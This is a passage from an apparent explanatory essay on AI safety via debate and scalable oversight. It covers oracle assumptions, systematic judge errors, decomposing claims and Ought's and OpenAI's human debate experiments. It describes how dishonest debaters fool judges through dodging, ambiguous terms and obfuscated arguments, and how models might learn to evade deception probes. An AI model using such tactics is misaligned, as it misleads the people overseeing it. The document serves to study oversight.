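How strong an assumption the oracle is depends on the leaf statement. The leaf statements below could all come up in a debate about the probes or caffeine.

| Leaf statement | How a judge could settle it | Why two careful judges might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| This program returns 7 on input 3 | Run the program | One of them made a slip |
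| The test report gives a detection rate of 95% | Read the report | One of them misread it |
| This study has a clear methodological flaw | Compare the study with the standards of its field | They draw the line for "clear" in different places |
| The larger model is similar enough for the trend to continue | Weigh past cases, theory and experience | They have different views of what makes models deceptive |

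Two judges who disagree about the program can run it again, but they can reread every argument about the similarity of two models and still disagree, because each relies on a different view of how deception arises. Extra time may even make each judge more committed to their own view.

Suppose six out of ten experts think the models are similar enough. An oracle with fixed answers has to return yes or no, and if it returns yes, Alice can use that answer as if all ten had agreed. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability 0.6, to match the experts' split, and the verdict depends only on this leaf, the procedure accepts with probability 0.6. This is between 1/3 and 2/3, where the 2023 theorem gives no guarantee.

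### Why a theorem has to survive a black box

Adding an oracle can also break theorems that are true without one. In complexity theory, a result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved has access to the same black box, whatever the box contains. The box might hold a random function, a powerful problem solver or a model of somebody's preferences. A human judge resembles such a box, since people can ask her questions but nobody can write her judgement down as a circuit. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has drawn from this the rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) starts from this rule.

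IP = PSPACE, one of the best-known theorems in the field, fails this test. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time judge can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover. If this worked with human judges, debate would not need Bob.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy. With 0 for false and 1 for true, these expressions give the usual truth values, but they also accept other numbers. A small counting problem shows how this helps the judge. Three of the four settings of x and y make "x or y" true, but Alice, who has no opponent, claims that all four do. All calculations use remainders after division by 101.

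1. The judge asks Alice to add up the expression for y = 0 and y = 1 and to state the result as a formula in x. The true formula is x + 1, which gives 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, for a total of 3. To reach 4, Alice has to send a different straight line, such as the constant 2.
2. The judge picks a random number, say x = 5. Alice's line gives 2 there and the true line gives 6. Two different lines meet at most once, so the judge has at most one chance in 101 of picking a point that hides the lie.
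3. Alice must now defend the value 2, so she states a formula in y for x = 5 whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 2. The true formula is 5 − 4y, which gives a total of 6, so hers is false again. The judge picks another random number, say y = 7.
4. The judge works out x + y − xy at x = 5 and y = 7. The result is −23, or 78 as a remainder, and the judge compares it with the value of Alice's formula at y = 7.

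Alice's false count goes undetected at most about 2% of the time. But step 4 requires the judge to evaluate the expression at x = 5 and y = 7, which are not truth values. This is easy for an arithmetic formula. Now suppose the expression contains a question to a person, and the bits x and y specify which question. The four settings of the bits give four questions. There is no question for x = 5 and y = 7, so the person has nothing to answer.

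The failure goes beyond this proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false when computations can consult a black box. If the box is filled at random, then with probability one, some problems in PSPACE have no single-prover interactive proof.

The result for debate still holds because the moves are always 0s and 1s. If H asks a person a question along the way, it is an ordinary question, and the rest of the proof of Theorem 1 stays the same. The halving trick also still works, because when the dispute narrows to a step at which the machine consulted the box, the judge can consult the box too and compare the answers.

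Debate works with a black box, but it needs a second player who has to play to win. The same tradeoff applies to NEXP, a much larger class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check. Two cooperating provers who cannot talk to each other can convince a judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP, but that proof also relies on arithmetic and fails with a black box. Competing debaters can reach NEXP with any black box if they may question isolated copies of each other.

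A theorem that relativises holds for every box, including one whose answer is always that the analogy is close enough. Passing the test therefore shows that debate can use a person's answers without any account of how she reaches them. The theorem would still hold if all her answers were wrong. The test also doesn't account for the limits of the debaters' own intuition.

### Doing without the second debater

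Chen and colleagues want to use a single prover because debate assumes two equally able models, one of which tells the truth, and they doubt that this is realistic. But Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can efficiently verify every computation that consults a black box. For example, a procedure might use people as the black box, asking them 10,000 questions and accepting only if every answer is yes. If a lone prover misreports one answer, the judge has to check nearly all of them to have a good chance of noticing. In a debate, the opposing debater would show the judge which answer was misreported.

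Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same when someone changes a small fraction of the oracle's answers. Suppose the verdict stays the same when any 1% of the 10,000 answers are changed. The prover writes down every question and answer and commits to the list with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that stops her from altering the list later. She then proves that the list leads to the verdict she claims. She can use known methods for this because this part of the computation doesn't consult a black box. The judge then opens entries at random and asks people those questions. If the prover falsified more than 100 answers, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she falsified 100 or fewer, the verdict is still correct. The number of checks depends on the 1%, so ten million questions would also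 need 300.

They think robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much. Rephrasing each question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, can also make a procedure more robust.

A majority vote works well when people make mistakes independently. If each of eleven people has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if 70% of people share a misconception, the same vote is wrong about 92% of the time. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI warns that judges' biases are highly correlated across time and between people. Asking more people then protects the judge against a prover who misreports their answers, but it doesn't correct the shared misconception.

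Repetition also doesn't reduce how much the verdict depends on a decisive question. For example, a 95% detection rate on a fixed test settles little if success on that test is not what the funder wanted to know. A hundred people can judge whether it is, instead of one, but the verdict still depends on their answers.

Chen and colleagues' other condition is that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, in which case the judge needs to consult it only once, at a random point. Any database can be extended into such a polynomial, so an archive of past judgements might qualify. But an archive holds only questions that somebody has already answered, and these are unlikely to include whether the probes will work in a model that nobody has built. A living judge does not qualify because, as in step 4 above, she can answer questions but cannot give values at the points between them.

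Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, offer a third way to work with one prover. The paper, which is mainly about privacy, shows that when a computation consults a black-box oracle, such as a physician or laboratory, a judge cannot in general verify it without risking exposure of the confidential data behind it. Debate does not remove this problem. Their solution is for the oracle to digitally sign each question and answer, so that anyone with the public key can check that the answer is genuine without asking again. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this works for every such computation, whether or not the computation is robust.

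A signature proves who gave an answer, but the judge still has to trust that the signer answered honestly and competently. For a research claim, a panel of experts could sign its opinion on each leaf, which would stop Alice from misquoting the panel. However, the panel would have to answer every question in the procedure, whereas in debate the models predict most of the answers and people decide only the disputed one.

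### Counting what the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) measures human effort by the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly. For problems in PSPACE, this number grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

In general, the number of bits the judge must read grows at least logarithmically with the length of the question. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each place to look based on the earlier bits, can look at no more than 2¹⁰ different places across all possible debates. If every bit of a million-bit question can affect the answer, the judge must be able to reach a million places, which requires reading about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose places at random reduces this by at most about three bits.

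The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is closer to a minimum than to a general figure, because the paper's method uses log₂ m + 3 queries, where m is the size of the judge's own computation. If m is a million cubed, the judge needs about 63 queries, which is still very few.

The paper counts bits but doesn't account for how hard each one is to decide. A jury's verdict is also one bit, even after a six-month trial. In the 2023 model, the judge's time does grow with the length of a query, so if a leaf about the similarity of two models comes with 200 pages of evidence, the judge has to read 200 pages for a single query. But the model counts only the time spent reading the evidence, not the time spent thinking about it.

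The method also works only if everyone knows the judge's circuit, since Alice has to write out its operations for Bob to check. If the final step is a human judgement, Alice can write down the question and the answer she expects, but no intermediate steps. Bob can then dispute only the whole judgement, and if he does, the judge must make it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human oracles and opaque judges, such as large language models, among their open problems.

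### Learning an unknown judge

In most of this theory, debaters know exactly what will convince the judge, but real debaters would have to learn it from verdicts. Lechner and colleagues model this learning as a series of rounds. In each round, one debater, the Proposer, predicts the answer to a new question and argues for it, while the other, the Responder, argues against it. Both know the class of possible judges but not which judge they face. After each round they see the judge's verdict, but they never see the true answer.

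Verdicts alone are enough to learn the truth because the model assumes that the judge validates the truth. This means that, for every question, the Proposer can argue for the true answer in a way that wins against any reply, but cannot do so for the false one. Lechner and colleagues count a mistake when an answer disagrees with the true answer, which only the mathematician analysing the game can see.

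One of their examples shows how debaters can fail even with such a judge. The judge can be pictured as open to only one of two kinds of argument, say experimental or theoretical. If the Proposer uses the right kind, the judge reaches the truth whatever the Responder says. Otherwise, the judge adopts the answer that the Responder names. The Proposer begins by guessing an answer and a kind of argument, and changes them only after losing.

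One time in four, the Proposer starts with the false answer and the wrong kind of argument. If the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, the judge then adopts the false answer in every round, so the Proposer never loses and never changes. The expected number of mistakes over 1,000 rounds is therefore at least 250, compared with at most 1.5 if the Responder always disagrees.

The usual standard judges a debater by how many rounds it loses in the worst case. Even an agreeable Responder is as good as any other by this standard, because every Responder loses every round against a Proposer who always argues correctly for the truth. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided. This fixes the example, but in another of their examples, opponents who follow the improved standard can be wrong half the time, while two cooperating debaters make at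 most one mistake. A few wrong verdicts can also lead to a much larger number of mistakes.

The main difficulty for research claims is the assumption that the judge validates the truth. If a panel tends to favour agendas with elegant theories, the debaters will learn to present elegant theories. They will get better verdicts from round to round, just as they would if they were learning which agendas work, and nobody will know the true answers in time to tell the two cases apart.

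### Mistakes that judges share

The repairs above handle random errors better than systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) starts from the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but nobody knows which ones. This assumption might hold and might be testable.

The protocol uses this assumption by letting Bob choose a set of questions, covering no more than, say, 1% of them, on which he distrusts the judge. When the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob can replace the judge's answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any 1% of questions. An argument for the probes that depends on a single analogy between small and large models would lose, because Bob would replace the judge's answers about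 that analogy. Alice would need further support that does not rely on it.

The rule may be too strict. A commenter on the post imagined replacing the person with a box that correctly outputs whether each computer program eventually stops, and debating whether one particular program does. The answers that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of the box's answers, so Bob can rewrite all of them. Questions about deception probes are also a tiny fraction of the questions people face, so Alice might lose even when the probes work. In that case, the rule that protects the judge from false claims would also reject true ones.

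The 1% error rate also depends on which set of questions it is measured over. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters steer towards. Suppose that people are right about 99% of a million ordinary questions and wrong about the other 10,000. If the debaters learn to end every dispute in one of 500 of those 10,000 questions, the judge will be wrong every time, although the 99% figure is still true. Developers can see which questions the debaters end on, but they may not know the ordinary distribution of questions. Whichever distribution they use, they still have to assume an error rate for it.

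There are reasons to expect debaters to find the bad questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes much of alignment research as "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It argues that training pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that these mistakes may not resemble human ones. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al.) warns that evaluators' biases can also produce systematic errors in oversight.

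The protocol is also hard to carry out because Bob's set of distrusted questions may be far too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up, with his memory reset every time. Developers can test Cliff on a sample of ordinary questions to check that he does not reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance about where people go wrong, and Irving does not know how to avoid this. UK AISI's agenda still lists as an open question whether a debater can block queries that exploit systematic human bias.

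Another commenter asked how anyone could measure the error rate when many of the questions have no known answers. The respondent said that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers, which would allow a partial estimate if the ordinary distribution is known. Alternatively, developers could raise the permitted fraction until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. The respondent admitted that this was not a great option, because it sets the fraction by what the system can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong. The estimate from larger teams works for a leaf such as "this study has a clear flaw", because a team with more time can examine more of the study. For "the models are similar enough", a larger team may only reproduce the original disagreement.

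### Judgements that take philosophy

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about decision theory, raised a related objection in an online discussion with Irving in 2025. Debaters may ask a judge something she has never considered, and she may give a confused answer or need to reason philosophically. People usually handle unfamiliar questions through philosophical reasoning, but it takes a long time. Dai doubted that training could wait for such reasoning or that a model could learn to imitate it.

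Irving broadly agreed with the concern. He hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when debaters lead the judge too far from familiar questions. He also suggested formalising part of the subject, so that people could check the formal rules on familiar cases and later debates could rely on them. Dai replied that the slowness of philosophy affects the rules too. Formal theories of rational choice and inductive reasoning looked good at first, but closer study turned up flaws. He knew of no formalisation of a philosophical problem that had held up over time.

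Irving thought that those philosophical theories had stood the test of time, as Newtonian physics has. Newton's laws are wrong at very high speeds, but physicists knew the range over which they had tested the laws long before they had a replacement. Debaters could likewise argue that a question lies outside the range where a theory is reliable, even if they cannot explain the better theory to the judge. This approach would leave some questions unanswered, and Irving accepted that it helps only if we do not need perfect answers to them. Dai worried that nobody can say exactly where the theories hold. He also thought that people accept bad philosophical arguments easily and are hard to talk out of them, so human progress in philosophy might not survive strong outside pressure.

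A further reply distinguished two kinds of difficult question. Some have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find. Debate has to handle these anyway, and they will probably come up in technical subjects before they do in philosophy. Others have no true answer to find, so people have to deliberate about what they want. The reply put questions of ethics, normativity and decision theory in this second group. It granted that choosing the wrong kind of deliberation could be disastrous, but treated this as a separate problem from making debate work.

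The claim about the probes involves both a question of fact and a judgment about acceptable risk. Someone could find out whether the probes catch 90% of deceptive answers in a larger model by training that model, at great expense. Training it would not settle whether 90% is good enough, which depends on how much undetected deception the funder will accept.

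## Whether the claim divides into parts that settle it

The judge's answers about leaf statements are useful only if together they settle the original claim. In the proof of Theorem 1, the question itself determines how to split it, but in a debate about the probes, someone has to choose the parts and how to combine them. A bad choice can lead even a judge who never errs to the wrong verdict.

### Sub-claims and the rule that combines them

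Li and colleagues define both ingredients exactly. A decomposition splits a claim x into sub-claims y₁, …, y_q. An aggregator M is a rule that takes the claim, the sub-claims and a yes-or-no answer zᵢ to each sub-claim, and returns an answer to the claim. If L(x) is the correct answer to x, the aggregator must satisfy

M(x, y, z) = L(x) whenever zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i.

Correct answers about the parts must produce the correct answer about the whole claim. The aggregator may reject a split, and the debater who proposed it then loses immediately.

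All parties agree on the aggregator before the debate begins, and a person must be able to verify that it has this property. Alice proposes the splits during the debate, first of the claim and then of whichever sub-claim is in dispute, until a single question to the human-judgement oracle settles what is left.

A simple aggregator is AND, which returns yes if every sub-claim is true and no otherwise. Li and colleagues also describe a majority rule for an AI system doing social science. Under this rule, a claim about a statistical method counts as true if most published papers in the area support it.

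The person's check matters more than one would think from the equation. If the claim about the probes is true, a rule that ignores the sub-claims and always returns yes satisfies the equation for that claim. Only someone who asks why the sub-claims should settle the claim would reject this rule.

The parts of a computation settle the whole by construction, because a run of 1,000 steps consists only of its first 500 and its last 500. The two halves of the prime count likewise cover every number in the range exactly once. Nobody has to argue for these splits, but for a research claim, Alice has to argue that her list of parts is complete, that its items don't overlap and that they combine in the way she says.

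### A tree for the probes

To defend the claim that the probes will still work after a 100-fold increase in compute, Alice might offer four sub-claims and support each with two further statements. A "feature" here is a pattern in a model's activations that a probe can pick out.

| Sub-claim | Statements one level down |
|---|---|
| The probes work today | They catch at least 90% of deceptive answers on a test that nobody used to build them. They respond to deception itself, and not to a topic or tone that often accompanies it. |
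| The features they read persist at scale | The same features appear in models of several sizes. A small classifier can still pick them out after a 100-fold increase in compute. |
| Training does not teach models to evade the probes | Developers do not reward models for escaping the probes. Training for other goals does not hide deception as a side effect. |
| Someone would notice failures | Testers have cases in which they know whether a model is deceiving. They check the probes on these cases before anyone relies on them. |

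The obvious aggregator is AND at both levels. It looks reasonable, but it fails the definition in both directions.

Joining the sub-claims with AND can reject a true claim. If nobody would notice a failure, the fourth sub-claim is false and AND returns no, even though the probes may work well. Whether anyone would notice affects how much to trust the test results and how safely a funder can rely on the probes, but not whether they work.

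Combining the sub-claims with AND can also lead to accepting a false claim. Larger models might deceive in a new way, for instance by choosing which true facts to leave out, using features that no existing probe reads. The old features might persist, training might not have taught evasion, and testers might be ready to notice failures. All four sub-claims would then be true and the claim still false, so Bob could search the whole tree without finding a false leaf.

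### What reading a single path can achieve

Some critics of debate have worried more about the size of such trees. In a 2022 forum post, one critic listed several assumptions behind debate. The first was that a concept must break down into parts that the judge can verify in a reasonable time. The critic tested this by imagining a trip back to 1800 to convince someone of the statement "Today I played Fortnite", which refers to a video game. The traveller would apparently have to explain electricity, computers and the internet first.

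Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the judge needs to see only one path through the tree. The full justification might have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes, but a debate narrows to one statement. If the opponent disputes the existence of electricity, the debate might end with the claim that two balloons rubbed on hair will repel each other slightly, which a person in 1800 could test.

The critic then asked why, when a claim has several necessary conditions, an opponent who loses on one would not simply move to the next. For example, to show that you played Fortnite, you must show both that playing it is possible and that you plausibly did so. Shah answered that the opponent gets one attempt and loses by switching objections, so a good opponent starts with the weakest condition.

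The critic conceded that the number of sub-claims was not a problem, and he and Shah agreed that the important question was whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Shah also persuaded the critic that refuting a lie is often easier than it looks, because the opponent only has to point out flaws and doesn't need to present a full alternative at once.

The concession is about the effort of reading a tree that justifies the claim. In the reply, Shah assumes that such a tree exists, as it does in chess, where the rules determine how the value of a position follows from the values of the positions one move later. No such rules connect the four sub-claims to the future of the probes. If the tree omits the new kind of deception, every path through it leads to a true statement.

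### Considerations that are missing, repeated or connected

Alice can repair the omission by adding a fifth sub-claim, that nothing else would make the probes fail. If the main claim is false, at least one sub-claim must then be false, because any reason for failure that the first four miss makes the fifth false. Debate suits sub-claims of this form because Bob can refute one with a single exception. He can name deception by omission, and he and Alice can then argue about whether it would defeat the probes. But he still has to think of it, and if he does so late in the debate, Alice may have little time to respond.

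The fifth sub-claim works less well when there are many small reasons for doubt and none is decisive. Suppose the first four sub-claims give the probes a 90% chance of success, which is odds of 9 to 1, and ten further considerations each reduce those odds by a fifth. Together they bring the odds down to 9 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.97 to 1, which is a probability of 49%. If Bob may raise only one, the probability falls to about 88%, and a judge will reasonably conclude that his objection makes little difference. The same would happen whichever of the ten he raised, so the judge would overestimate the probability that the claim is true.

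The same evidence can also be counted more than once. Suppose three test results each triple the odds in favour of the probes. If the results are independent, even odds become 27 to 1, or about 96%. If all three come from the same set of test questions, the second and third may add nothing, leaving the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%. All three reports could be accurate, so Bob would find nothing to correct in any of them. The majority rule for published papers has the same weakness. If six of nine papers support a method but all six use one dataset, and the other three each use a separate one, the vote is six to three in favour when counted by paper and three to one against when counted by dataset.

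Some findings can only be interpreted alongside others. Suppose the probes raise fewer alarms in a new model than in the last one. This supports the probes if independent tests show that the new model deceives less, but counts against them if the tests show that it deceives more. An aggregator can handle such cases, because the definition allows any rule, including one that lists a verdict for every combination of answers. But four sub-claims have 16 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Nobody could agree on a million verdicts one by one, so the parties need a simple rule and reasons to think it is right.

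### The case from holism

Alice might resolve these difficulties with a better list, but confirmation holism suggests that no list would be good enough. On this view, evidence bears on whole bodies of belief and never on one statement alone.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that an experiment can never condemn an isolated hypothesis. One of his examples is the hypothesis that the vibration in polarised light is parallel to the plane of polarisation. O. Wiener worked out that, if this were so, a certain arrangement of light beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. The bands did not appear, and he concluded that the hypothesis was false. But his prediction also relied on other assumptions, including that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep the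 hypothesis by taking potential energy as the measure of brightness instead. The experiment showed that at least one assumption was wrong, without showing which.

A test of the probes can leave the same uncertainty. If the detection rate drops from 95% to 60% in a somewhat larger model, the features may have changed, training may have taught the model to evade the probes, or the people who labelled the test answers may have mistaken ordinary errors for deception. Debate prevents Alice from switching between these explanations whenever Bob attacks one, because she must commit to an answer on every sub-claim at once. But her commitment doesn't help the judge decide which explanation is correct.

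Duhem compared a physicist repairing a theory to a doctor, who cannot dissect a patient and has to infer the cause of an illness from disorders that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one by one. The halving trick in the proof of Theorem 1 is like the watchmaker's method, and it works because the parts of a computation can be examined separately.

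He limited the argument to physics and to sciences that borrow its instruments. In the physiology of his time, a researcher could cut a nerve and describe what happened without relying on the theory under test. Research on probes is closer to physics, since a model's activations are only numbers without a theory of what they represent.

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, went further, holding that statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body" and that the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science. In his view, we can keep any statement, whatever we observe, if we make large enough changes elsewhere, and we can also revise any statement, even a law of logic. The two arguments differ enough in scope that Gillies, a philosopher of science, presents them as separate theses before combining elements of both.

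In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) brought a similar idea into psychology. He contrasted specialised mental systems, or modules, with processes such as thinking and forming beliefs, which he suspected were not modular. He called belief "isotropic" if any established fact might turn out to be relevant to any hypothesis, and "Quinean" if the support for a hypothesis depends on features of the whole system of beliefs, such as its simplicity. Fodor thought that cognitive science had made almost no progress on thought and belief formation, and that this might be because they are not modular.

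Both properties make it harder to settle the claim by dividing it into parts. If belief about the probes is isotropic, Alice can never be sure that her list of sub-claims is complete, because a result from neuroscience or economics might matter. If it is Quinean, some considerations may belong to no sub-claim. Suppose one theory of how models represent deception explains twenty findings, while a rival needs a separate explanation for each. This favours the first theory, but a judge who examines the findings one at a time will miss it.

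### How far holism reaches

Holism is about support, whereas the definition of an aggregator is about truth, so the two can be compatible. "The features persist and no training teaches evasion" is true exactly when both halves are true, even if no experiment can test them separately. Holism does not affect the prime count. It applies when the judge has to decide a sub-claim in isolation, and when the sub-claims are evidence for the claim rather than parts of it.

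Most sub-claims about the future of a research agenda are evidence for or against the main claim, and don't settle it. The same is true of the published papers in Li and colleagues' example, since a statistical assumption isn't sound merely because most papers support it. Li and colleagues introduce the majority rule by supposing that "we would believe this claim" if most correct papers agreed. A debate under that rule can establish that the literature meets the agreed standard for belief, but the standard might still lead to the wrong conclusion. In the definition, L(x) now represents whether the evidence meets our standard rather than whether the claim is true.

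Quine also concedes that some statements are closely tied to particular experiences, which helps debate. If we walked down Elm Street and found no brick houses, we would give up the statement that there are brick houses there, not a law of physics. He regards this tie as a loose association, reflecting which statements people would choose to revise in practice. "The test report gives a detection rate of 95%" is tied to experience in this way, and a judge can decide it almost independently of other claims. "The features persist at scale" is much further from any single observation.

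The philosopher of science Larry Laudan, whose reply appears in the same anthology as Duhem's text, argued that claims of this kind are harmless in the versions that are true, and that the dramatic versions are false. Alice could save her claim about the features by declaring every unfavourable test faulty, but a sensible judge need not find this as plausible as the conclusion that her claim is false. On this view, a judge can still assess sub-claims well despite holism, but those assessments are about plausibility and depend on many other beliefs that the debate never examines.

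### Debating the rule itself

A defender of debate can reply that Bob may attack the aggregator as well as the sub-claims. If Alice counts one dataset three times, Bob can say so, and Alice must then defend the statement "these three results are independent" like any other.

Irving and colleagues noted that challenges to a summary of the evidence work perfectly when the considerations simply add together. Multiplying odds becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, so each of the ten small doubts can count one point against the probes. If Alice claims that all ten together count for only one point, Bob can repeatedly halve the set of doubts in dispute, as in the prime count. After at most four rounds they are arguing about the weight of a single doubt, which is all the judge looks at even though Bob has used all ten.

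The same method can check a detection rate over a million test answers in about 20 rounds, the last of which checks whether the probe flagged one particular answer. Irving and colleagues add that the debaters must be able to specify smaller and smaller subsets in a way the judge understands, and compute the statistics for each subset. For arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, they suggest requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point. Bob can then attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated her confidence in it.

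But adding up the points is justified only if the weight of each doubt doesn't depend on how the others turn out, and the judge has to assign those weights. A person may easily recognize that a doubt is serious but find it very hard to say whether it should take off one point or half a point. If Alice wants to use a more sophisticated method that allows for connections between the doubts, she must first convince the judge that the method is sound, which Irving and colleagues concede might be impossible.

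Dividing a claim can also start a regress. Suppose Bob accepts every sub-claim but denies that they settle the claim. "These sub-claims settle the claim" is also a claim, so Alice can split it into parts, and Bob can accept those parts but question the rule that combines them. The regress must stop at the debate's last move, but it can stop at different kinds of statement.

- In the prime count, Bob's objection ends with a check that the two halves cover the whole range without overlapping. The judge only needs to compare the endpoints.
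- In the dispute about shared data, it ends with whether two reports used the same test questions, which the judge can look up.
- If Bob says that Alice has overlooked deception by omission, it ends with how much that should count. Alice may split this question again, for instance into how common such deception will be and how much harm it will do. But someone then has to decide how those two combine, and the last decision is a judgement of importance that no further fact in the debate can settle.

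Li and colleagues avoid the regress by having everyone accept the aggregator in advance. Their guarantee therefore does not cover a debate in which the parties disagree about the aggregator, unless they can agree on a second rule for resolving that disagreement. Li and colleagues also allow an aggregator to reject a correct decomposition that is too hard to verify, provided it accepts most of the obviously valid ones.

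For research claims, this permission could lead to wrong verdicts. Dozens of small signs, none of which means much alone, may rightly convince an experienced researcher that an agenda will fail. If she cannot turn them into a short list with a rule that others can verify, a strict aggregator makes her lose although she is right. A looser rule, such as "the claim is false if most considerations count against it", would let her win, but it would also reward an opponent who padded the list with trivial points. Rules that let one mistaken sub-claim overturn the verdict pose a related danger, and the protocol of Li and colleagues restricts how fragile a decomposition may be.

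### Early experiments on divided reasoning

Before the recent theorems appeared, researchers had begun to test with human participants whether reasoning divides into separate pieces. They called the idea factored cognition, in which people do difficult intellectual work by splitting it into small tasks that someone can complete without seeing the rest. It is closely related to amplification, a training method in which a person breaks a question into sub-questions, an AI system answers them, and the person assembles the answers. Irving and colleagues point out that debate can work even when humans cannot find the right sub-questions, because the debaters search for them.

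Some problems divide easily. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a participant recalled a problem about prime numbers that clearly needed a fast primality test, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the full problem. The discussion describes the relay experiment as one small data point on factored cognition.

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested less tidy claims, about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim from sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations intended to rebut it. The judges never saw the review. Each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence for that step. The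 steps were combined with AND, so one step that the judges found unlikely was enough to reject the claim.

The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, and more than 2,700 judgements. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims the procedure accepted.

| What the judges evaluated | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
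| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim with sub-claims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Dividing the argument helped somewhat, but the figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose the settings for combining judgements after seeing the data, and separately for each row. With the median judgement and a threshold of 75%, accuracy for the arguments with sub-claims was only 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the experiment could not show whether adding sub-claims was better than using quotations alone.

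Under one fixed setting, the procedure accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, discussed its charged reception and was excited that it was spreading. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. No sub-claim connected the excitement to the politics, but the second expert could not point this out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and a quotation cannot show that something is missing.

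In another case, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Ought describes this kind of case as a quotation that makes a claim more than 60% likely to someone who reads only the quotation, but less than 10% likely to someone who has read the whole review. The context that changes the meaning may be scattered over 5,000 characters, while a rebuttal could contain only about 200. Short extracts didn't give judges the context they needed even for a film review, which is tiny compared with a research field.

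The procedure also rejected twelve true claims. In six of these cases, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that show a film is avant-garde, though no single sentence conveys this. Ought expected larger trees to help, and proposed letting rebuttals include explanations so that an expert could say what was missing. It had tested neither change when it published the results. Debate already allows explanations in rebuttals, and its judges usually read the whole exchange instead of one isolated step. But Ought's experts had the complete review when they decided which claims were true, and nobody can read everything that bears on whether the probes will scale.

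## When the debaters cannot find the flaw

A false sub-claim helps Bob only if he can find it. In Theorem 1, he always can, because the debaters have unlimited computation and can search the whole tree. Real debaters have to stop searching at some point. In 2020, researchers who had been running debates between people reported that a dishonest debater can exploit this limit, and that none of their rules prevented it.

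### Physics debates between people

The debates began as a project at OpenAI in 2019. People who knew physics well debated as stand-ins for very capable AI systems, and people who knew little physics judged. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a demanding target of judges picking the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate.

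The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose problems need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and then melts into that weight of water. But a confident speaker can easily make the bubble seem important.

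In the first debates, the two sides simply exchanged short messages. These debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered attention away from their weak points. The team therefore made the debaters state separate claims and continue with one disputed claim at a time.

Debaters could exploit ambiguous words. A debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one part of an argument and only the ice in another. The team addressed this with cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment the phrase was first used. The copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

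Workers hired online often read carelessly, so the team accepted as judges only those who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong. Together, these requirements selected careful readers who still found the debate questions hard.

Even after all these changes, a dishonest debater could still make an argument with a flaw that neither debater could find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano named this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

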